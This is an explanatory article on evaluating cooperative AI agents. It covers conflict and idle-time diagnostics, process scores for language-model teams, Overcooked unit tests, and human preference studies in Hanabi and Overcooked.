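Three agents chose task 1 at step 0, which counts as one conflict but leaves two agents idle for a step. Conflict rate and forced idle time are therefore both worth reporting. With five agents and 12 tasks, two of the methods that Cardei and colleagues tested had the same conflict rate, 0.26. But forced idle time was 0.30 per opportunity for FDQN, which chooses centrally for the whole team, and 0.53 for IQL, whose agents learn and choose separately, so more of IQL's agents must have chosen each disputed task.

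Cardei and colleagues measure division of labour in STAT by counting how many different tasks the agents take on. This count gives little information beyond throughput, because each task goes to exactly one agent, so the total equals the number of tasks. In the published results, the figure per agent is almost exactly the throughput divided by the number of agents. Readers also can't tell from this figure whether one agent did most of the tasks.

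The participation balance that they use for foraging can reveal this. If $p_i$ is agent $i$'s share of all successful contributions and $N$ is the number of agents, the balance is

$$B = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log N}$$

The normalized entropy of the agents' shares of the work is 1 if everyone contributes equally and 0 if one agent does everything. For two cooks who serve six soups, a 3–3 split gives 1, a 5–1 split gives 0.65 and a 6–0 split gives 0. But if the evaluator counts only soups served, a cook who loads every pot while her partner serves gets a share of 0, so the count should include every useful action. Even then, an unequal split may be best if one cook is faster or closer to the stations.

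### Similar returns, different conflicts

Cardei and colleagues compared nine training methods in nine versions of STAT, with 3 to 9 agents and 6 to 100 tasks. One method needed too much computation to run on the six larger versions, so 276 pairs of methods could be compared within the same version. In 121 of these pairs, the two methods' mean returns were within 1% of each other. Forced idle time differed at least twofold in 38 of these 121 pairs, and conflicts did in 31.

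Cardei and colleagues also report that 38 pairs had a twofold gap in at least one of the two measures. The 31 pairs must all be among these 38, so the two findings aren't separate.

Some of the results are also duplicates. MAPPO and IPPO have identical figures, including confidence intervals, in seven of the nine versions, probably because every agent in STAT sees the whole state, which removes the main difference between the two methods. In those versions, comparing a third method with both of them counts the same comparison twice. Removing the duplicates leaves 98 pairs with similar returns and hardly changes the share of pairs with a twofold gap in idle time.

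Some of the gaps may be due to chance, since each method had only five seeds. In the smallest version, for instance, DQN had 2.3 times as many conflicts per opportunity as IPPO, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Other gaps are clear. In one version, five agents had 50 tasks on the largest grid. The returns of IQL and MAA2C, an actor-critic method, differed by 0.1%, and both completed 0.189 tasks per step. But IQL's agents lost 0.218 steps per opportunity while MAA2C's lost 0.033, and the confidence intervals were far apart.

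To test whether agents have conflicts only because the reward doesn't discourage them, Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with a penalty of one point for every agent that lost a conflict. The conflict rate fell by 22.4% for FDQN, 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for IQL, while the return, not counting the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for each. The drop for IQL is no larger than the uncertainty in its conflict rate in the main experiment, so it may be noise.

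Diagnostics can also help explain a return that does change. When the team grew from three agents to five with the same 12 tasks, MAA2C's return fell from 513 to 507, even though throughput rose by a third and the team finished in about 22 steps instead of 29. Conflicts per opportunity rose from 0.12 to 0.18. But each agent also loses a point for almost every step it takes part in, so a larger team can earn less even when it finishes sooner.

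### Foraging and warehouse work

In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect food. Each agent and each item of food has a level, and agents can load an item only if their combined levels are high enough. In the two-agent version where both see everything, MAPPO had a return of 0.984 and IQL 0.994. MAPPO failed in 53% of its loading attempts and IQL in 19%. IQL also collected food 16% faster.

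The failed loads are weaker evidence of poor coordination than they seem. Cardei and colleagues separately counted the failures in which the agents beside the food were strong enough together but didn't all try to load it. These made up only 3% of MAPPO's attempts. In nearly all the other failures, the agents beside the food couldn't have loaded it even if they had all tried. For example, an agent that arrives first and keeps trying while it waits for its partner will fail many times without delaying anyone. The difference in speed is better evidence that IQL's agents worked together more efficiently. The return didn't reflect this difference because both teams nearly always collected all the food in the end.

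The warehouse results show why an evaluator shouldn't interpret a diagnostic on its own. In Robotic Warehouse, agents carry shelves through narrow aisles and see only part of the building. With four agents in the larger warehouse, 0.16% of MAPPO's forward moves were blocked, compared with 2.3% of IPPO's. But MAPPO's agents made only 0.12 deliveries per 500-step episode, compared with 2.7 for IPPO's, and agents that rarely carry shelves have few reasons to meet in an aisle.

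The same comparison is even more misleading in steps per delivery, which should be low for an efficient team. MAPPO averaged 42 and IPPO 132, but the software records a 0 for any episode without deliveries, which lowers the average. Total steps divided by total deliveries is about 4,200 for MAPPO and 185 for IPPO. Cardei and colleagues warn readers about the zeros, but a reader who saw only the averages would wrongly choose MAPPO.

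### When a hidden difference matters

A difference in conflicts may not matter if it doesn't change the return. Comparing IQL and MAA2C with 50 tasks is a good test of this, because the published figures are enough to estimate how much time was lost to conflicts.

At least one agent gets a task at every opportunity, so 50 tasks allow at most 50 opportunities. IQL's agents therefore lost at most 11 steps per episode ($0.218 \times 50$), and MAA2C's lost fewer than two. An episode lasted about 265 steps, or 1,320 steps of working time for the five agents together. The nearly sevenfold difference in idle time was less than 1% of the team's time. Ratios of small counts often look large, so reports should also give the counts.

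Conflicts waste so little time here because STAT resolves them before any agent moves. Real robots without a central dispatcher might discover a conflict only when the second robot arrives at the task. In this version of STAT, an agent spends about 26 steps on each task, including travel. If each of IQL's 11 lost steps were instead a wasted trip of that length, the loss would equal about a fifth of the team's working time, and the same conflict rate would be a serious fault.

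The return also leaves out energy use and wear unless the designer included them. Two delivery robots that block each other may still arrive on time, but they brake and accelerate more often. An evaluator can estimate whether a diagnostic matters by multiplying the number of events it counts by the cost of each event in deployment.

A human teammate's time is often the most valuable resource, but it isn't clear how people feel about idle time. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) showed online participants videos of a person and a robot working at a shared table. In one set of videos, the person's idle time ranged from 73% to 86%, yet ratings of how fluently the team worked hardly differed. An earlier study by Hoffman linked more human idle time with higher ratings, perhaps because viewers thought the person was getting a rest.

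Time when both teammates were idle had a clearer effect. Viewers rated the team as less fluent when this time rose from 3.3% to 5.1% of the task. But the videos also differed in how long the two worked at the same time, so either change could be responsible. The viewers also weren't waiting for the robot themselves, so an evaluator who wants to treat idle time as a burden on human partners should ask those partners about it.

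The choice of diagnostics can also introduce bias. An evaluator who calculates twenty of them will probably find a large difference between any two agents on at least one, and can then devise an explanation to fit it. Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that their framework relies on the researcher's judgement. The best protection is to choose the diagnostics, their denominators and the direction that counts as better before seeing the results, and then to report every diagnostic chosen.

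### Process scores for language-model teams

Evaluations of language-model teams also rely too heavily on outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found that most benchmarks report only task success. Some newer ones also score how the agents worked.

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two language-model cooks separate equipment and tells only one of them the recipe. The benchmark scores requests for help separately from responses. Each counts as correct if it moves the team forward along one of the action sequences the researchers listed in advance. Most of the ten models tested, which are now old, were better at responding than at making the right request. The scoring works because the 30 recipes have few good solutions. In a more open task, a team that found an unlisted solution would lose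 points for it.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, tested 11 models on 897 simulated household tasks with two to four agents. Each task targets one kind of coordination: dividing up chores, doing things in the right order, sharing a tool or handing objects over. Each has its own process score between 0 and 1. When agents have to share a knife, for example, the score is

$$C = \left(1 - \frac{c}{a}\right)\min\left(1, \frac{M^*}{L}\right)$$

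where $a$ is the number of attempts to use the knife, $c$ is the number of collisions over it, $L$ is the number of steps taken and $M^*$ is the length of a reference solution. A team with two collisions in ten attempts that takes 40 steps instead of 30 scores $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$.

The table shows success rates and process scores for five of the models.

| Model | Success, all tasks | Process score, all tasks | Success, shared tool | Process score, shared tool |
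|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 84.8% | 0.90 | 96.5% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 0.87 | 93.9% | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 0.71 | 75.7% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.7% | 0.63 | 17.0% | 0.77 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-16B | 29.5% | 0.75 | 1.7% | 0.86 |

Cosmos3-Nano-16B has a higher overall process score than Claude Haiku 4.5, although it succeeded less than half as often. With a shared tool, it scored 0.86 but failed nearly every task. This can happen because, as in the warehouse, a team that does little can easily avoid conflicts. Under the formula, a team that picks up the knife once without a collision and soon stops gets the full score, even if it never cuts anything.

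Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 63.1% of episodes, but only 47.2% of its episodes had legal plans, meaning plans with no forbidden or premature actions. At least 15.9% of its episodes therefore succeeded with an illegal plan. Chen and colleagues conclude that the success rate overstates how well such a model coordinates. That conclusion is reasonable if the plan used a shortcut that would be unsafe in a real home, but less so if an agent merely tried a closed drawer and then opened it.

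In these tests, a single model saw what every agent saw and chose all their actions, so the results measure how well one model plans for a team, not how well separate agents cooperate. Chen and colleagues also tested four models on 240 of the tasks with a separate decision-maker for each agent. Average success fell from 48.0% to 36.7%, or to 39.6% when the agents could send messages. The process score also fell, from 0.69 to 0.63 without messages and 0.65 with them.

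A process score is less useful if it already includes the outcome. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put teams of 3 to 20 language-model agents in an online role-playing game and measured the share of their actions that contributed to success. To identify these actions, a language model traced causes backwards from the final result, and a human annotator agreed with 82% of a sample of its judgements. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 52% of the main tasks and scored 0.320, which Shu and colleagues interpret to mean that less than a third of all actions were useful.

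But every failed task counts as 0 in that average, even if most of the agents' actions brought the team closer to the goal. In successful tasks, 61% of Gemini 3 Flash's actions contributed, and multiplying this share by the success rate, $0.52 \times 0.61$, gives almost exactly the reported score. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower overall score, 0.294, but a higher share in successful tasks, 65%. This doesn't prove that its teams were more efficient, since it succeeded in fewer tasks, which may have been easier. Comparing the two models only on tasks that both completed would be fairer.

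Better process scores don't always bring better results. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026), pairs of coding agents added different features to the same software, and their changes were then merged. Letting the agents exchange messages substantially reduced the number of merge conflicts for all five models, but didn't raise the share of tasks in which both features worked. Two changes can merge cleanly and still fail the tests, for instance because one agent relied on code that the other had promised but never wrote.

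## Targeted tests and human judgements

Process scores are averages too, so a failure in one episode in a hundred barely changes them. Suppose an agent usually earns 120 points in Overcooked but stalls and earns nothing whenever people leave spare plates on the counters. If people do this in 1% of episodes, the agent's mean return is 118.8. With 120 test episodes and a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the mean is 2.7, so the 1.2-point drop would be too small to notice.

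The failure may not occur in the test episodes. If its probability is 1% per episode, there is a 30% chance that it won't occur in 120 independent episodes. If its probability is 0.1%, that chance rises to 89%, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At that rate, an agent that plays 10,000 episodes a day with the public would fail this way about ten times a day.

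Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, first tried testing Overcooked agents with people, but the players' behaviour varied so much that a clear result would have needed a huge sample. So the researchers turned to unit tests, which programmers use to check that a program gives the right answer in specific cases where it might go wrong.

### Unit tests for cooperative agents

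The method has four steps.

1. List unusual situations. Some involve the state of the kitchen, such as counters full of objects. Others involve the partner, such as someone who has just started to learn the game.
2. Turn each situation into a specific starting position with one response that any person would recognise as right, and set a time limit.
3. Make several versions that differ in small details, such as where the cooks and objects are. A trained agent's behaviour can depend on details that shouldn't matter, so a single version could mislead.
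4. Watch trained agents play, and play with them in odd ways, to find situations that nobody thought of at first.

The agent's score is the share of test runs in which it responds correctly in time. The Overcooked suite has ten kinds of test in three groups. Here is one from each group.

| Group | Situation | Response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| States | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
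| Partners | The agent is blocking a partner who is carrying soup | Move out of the way |
| Partners, with memory | The partner stays still | Take over the partner's work |

The right response is about the same for every partner in the first group, but depends on the partner in the other two. The last test requires memory because a partner who has paused for one step looks just like one who has left the keyboard.

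Knott and colleagues developed the method on the original Overcooked kitchens, then designed four new kitchens to check that it wasn't tailored to the originals. They trained agents by reinforcement learning with two kinds of simulated human: models that imitate recorded play, and hand-built planners with human-like flaws. They scored each agent over 50 runs of the tests and measured its mean return with 20 validation partners it hadn't trained with, ten of each kind.

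No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests. A planner with its settings at their most capable passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests, so impossible tests can't explain most of the trained agents' failures. But this planner has no memory, except that it moves at random when it gets stuck, so passing the memory tests is weak evidence that an agent remembers anything about its partner. Erasing or swapping the agent's memory is a better check.

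Knott and colleagues also tested the simulated humans themselves, and these results show most clearly how much a mean can hide.

| Simulated human | Mean return | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 71.8 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| Planner fitted to human play | 77.7 | 81% | 74% | 53% |

The planner's mean return was only 8% higher, but it passed nearly four times as many state tests.

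When the researchers changed training so that episodes began from varied states taken from games between people, test scores rose in nearly every group, but mean return stayed about the same for agents trained with imitation models and fell for agents trained with planners. Someone choosing by mean return would have rejected the change or seen no reason to make it.

In Gessler and colleagues' experiments, varied start states raised the mean return with unfamiliar partners. Their start states came from games among the same agents later paired for testing, which may explain the difference. Knott and colleagues' start states came from human games, but their validation partners were simulated.

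The mean could also make an agent look better than it was. Agents trained with a mixture of imitation models and planners had a much higher mean return than agents trained with imitation models alone, but about the same test scores. The validation partners were the same kind of mixture, which probably favoured the agents trained with it. The increase in mean return also came entirely from one kitchen, Bottleneck, where a narrow corridor forces the cooks to take turns.

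### Ambiguous situations and missing tests

Suppose a pot needs an onion and the partner is already holding a dish. The agent is closer to the onions, so it should fetch one. If the partner's hands were empty, fetching either an onion or a dish could be right, depending on what the partner likes to do. Knott and colleagues left out situations like the second, which they found were rare. But two competent cooks are most likely to clash in those situations, so the suite tests basic competence better than it tests whether partners can agree on a plan.

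They suggest accepting any of several reasonable responses. Another option is to start an episode in the ambiguous situation and compare the agent's return with that of the best response to the same partner. This avoids having to decide in advance which action is right, but it requires a good approximation of the best response.

A perfect score wouldn't prove that an agent is robust, because no suite includes every situation. The pass rate also doesn't estimate how often the agent will fail in deployment. An agent that fails 35% of the tests may fail in far fewer than 35% of real episodes if the test situations are rare. To estimate the damage, an evaluator needs to know how often each situation occurs and how many points the agent loses by failing in it.

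Developers can also train agents on the tests, especially now that Knott and colleagues have published theirs. An agent that has practised picking up abandoned soups may still fail when its partner abandons an onion. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some kinds of test secret, not just versions of a known test.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for Hanabi. It keeps its test partners on a server instead of releasing them. Entrants must register their experiment in advance, and they get a single run of 1,000 games.

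### Extending and automating the tests

*Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) includes a larger set of Overcooked tests for language-model agents, covering 22 kitchens. It separately tests whether an agent changes its plan when it should, without being asked, and whether the change is reasonable.

Writing tests by hand is slow, and some researchers search for failures automatically. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes a search that varies the positions of objects and the actions and speed of a simulated person working with a robot. The search looks for cases in which the team does badly and keeps a varied collection of them, not only the worst. The collection can include failures in which the robot misjudged the person's goal and failures in which it judged correctly. Some arrangements of objects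 led to failure even when the simulated person acted almost perfectly.

Automatic searches are harder to use for cooperation because a partner can make success impossible. A search that freely controls the partner can make it stand in front of the serving counter, and every agent will then score 0. Knott and colleagues decided against an unrestricted adversary for this reason. An evaluator could instead keep only the cases where a best response to the partner scores well.

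Automatic testing is still developing. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) compares ways of generating difficult scenarios for a robot that must visit the right tiles and avoid obstacles. The researchers ran each scenario 50 times and recorded whether the robot succeeded, ran out of time or went to a wrong tile. These outcomes are easier to judge than teamwork, because when a search finds a cooperative team with a low score, someone still has to work out whether the agent was at fault.

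### Score and preference in Hanabi

An agent can pass every test and still be unpleasant to work with, so researchers also ask people about the agents they play with. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two agents. One, SmartBot, follows rules written by a programmer. The other had learned through Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues designed for coordinating with unfamiliar partners. The participants didn't know which agent was which.

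The two agents' scores weren't significantly different ($p = 0.71$). This doesn't prove that the agents were equally good, since the sample was small and some decks are harder than others. People's judgements were much clearer. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Only the question about mental workload showed no clear difference.

People's own scores don't explain this preference. Three participants reached 24 out of 25 in at least one game with the Other-Play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

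Participants complained that the Other-Play agent ignored their hints, and some gave up on working with it. The 19 more experienced players rated it much lower than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner whose moves they can't interpret.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) examines whether measurements of Hanabi agents made without human players can predict which agents people prefer as teammates. It compares metrics based on task performance, information theory and game theory with the preferences of 241 people. A team's final score predicted preferences less well than some other measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were.

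The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge tests agents with human proxies rather than people, so it doesn't add to this evidence. Dizdarević and colleagues write that people still need to play with these proxies to validate them. But the challenge reports medians as well as means, and these show differences that a person would notice. The table shows four of the methods in two-player games.

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
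|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| FCP | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play (IPPO) | 10.16 | 14 |

FCP and Other-Play have nearly the same mean. But the Other-Play agent scored at least 19 in half its games, so it must have averaged less than 9 in the other half. Someone who plays with it will probably have either a good game or a very bad one. The proxies can react to their partner's moves during a game, but they can't report whether they would want to play again.

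### Score and preference in Overcooked

In recent Overcooked studies, the agent with the highest score has usually had the best ratings too. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, 66 people played with three agents and then ranked them. The paper's own agent, PIP, had a mean return of 476 and was the first choice of 48 people. GOAT averaged 370 and was the first choice of eight people, while GAMMA averaged 356 and was the first choice of ten. The differences between GOAT and GAMMA are too small to mean much on either measure.

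*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* had a similar result with 73 people and six agents. Each person played once with every agent, in random order, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CECP, which had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, had the highest mean return. People also rated it the most adaptable, least frustrating and least likely to get in their way.

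A person's impression that an agent adapted is weak evidence that it did, because a good fixed policy might feel just as helpful. Tests with artificial partners provide better evidence of adaptation. In the same situations, CECP acted differently depending on its partner's skill, and the difference was greater than chance in all five original kitchens. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled. With a weaker partner, it tended to walk to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

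Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, also tested teams of two people and one agent. Ten people played alone with each of three agents, and another 20 played in pairs. The researchers' own agent, IBTS, scored significantly higher than both rivals in one of the three kitchens for each team size. For example, it averaged 479 with pairs of people in Forced Coordination, compared with 435 and 423 for the others. (Their scoring also rewards steps such as loading onions, so these figures aren't comparable with returns that count only served soups.)

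People generally rated IBTS well compared with the other agents. But in the three-player teams, they trusted their human teammate more than any agent, including IBTS, the highest-scoring one.

Ratings and scores probably agree more often in Overcooked because a bad partner visibly slows the team down. In Hanabi, a team can score well even when one player repeatedly makes moves the other finds senseless. Agreement also depends on which agents are compared. PIP scored 29% more than its nearest rival, while the two agents in the 2021 Hanabi study had similar scores, so other qualities could influence the ratings more.

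### Designing sessions with people

With few participants, only very consistent differences are statistically significant. If ten people each choose between two agents, nine must choose the same one for a two-sided test to reach the usual 5% level. With 30 people, 21 are enough. Sheng and Paleja had ten people or ten pairs per condition, so the lack of significant differences in the other kitchens doesn't show that the agents were equally good there. The two members of a pair play the same games, so 20 people in pairs provide less independent evidence about an agent than 20 people who play separately.

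Short games make scores noisy. The best response in the earlier adaptation example serves only five soups in 200 steps, so one soup changes its score by a fifth. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used four-minute games partly to reduce this randomness. A short session also can't show whether people would learn to work with an agent that seems strange at first, or tire of one that seems pleasant. Hanabi players normally discuss conventions before a game and review their play afterwards, but the 2021 study allowed for neither.

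People improve with practice. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores were significantly higher in the second set of three games, whichever agent came second. Siu and colleagues balanced the order across participants so that practice would not favour either agent. Sheng and Paleja randomised the order of the agents but always used the kitchens in the same order. This keeps the comparison between agents fair, but practice could explain some of the difference between kitchens.

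Balancing the order doesn't stop one agent from affecting the rating of the next. An ordinary partner may seem excellent after a terrible one. Comparing only the first agent each person played with avoids this, but uses much less of the data.

Participants may also treat an agent differently if they know what it is. Kang and colleagues hid which training method each agent came from. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) gave people and agents random usernames and made the agents wait longer before difficult moves, so that response times wouldn't identify them. Its AI agents tended to be better partners than experts for less experienced players, while experts did best with other experts. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, but a study that recruits only one kind of player could easily miss such a difference.

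Agents can gain an advantage in real-time games by reacting faster. Sheng and Paleja's version of Overcooked prevents this by waiting until every player has chosen an action before moving on, but this also removes the time pressure that makes coordination difficult in a real kitchen.

An evaluator comparing training methods should also use several trained agents from each. In the study with 73 people, the researchers drew each participant's partner at random from eight agents trained with the same method but different random seeds.

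Ratings of an agent are easier to interpret alongside ratings of a human partner, since a 4 out of 5 means little if people give everyone a 4. In one study in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two agents. The paper used data from this and two other studies, 409 people in all, to develop and validate two questionnaires on how people perceive cooperation and teamwork. Reusing an established questionnaire makes studies easier to compare.

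People can also hide an agent's faults by changing their own behaviour. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people playing with an agent tended to take over delivering soups instead of loading the pots, while the team's performance stayed about the same. Biswas and colleagues likewise found agents that did not use most of their human partners' offers.

It therefore helps to record who did each part of the work and to ask people how much effort the game took. A low workload rating can mean that the agent was helpful, but in the 2021 Hanabi study it often meant that the person had become frustrated and stopped trying to cooperate.
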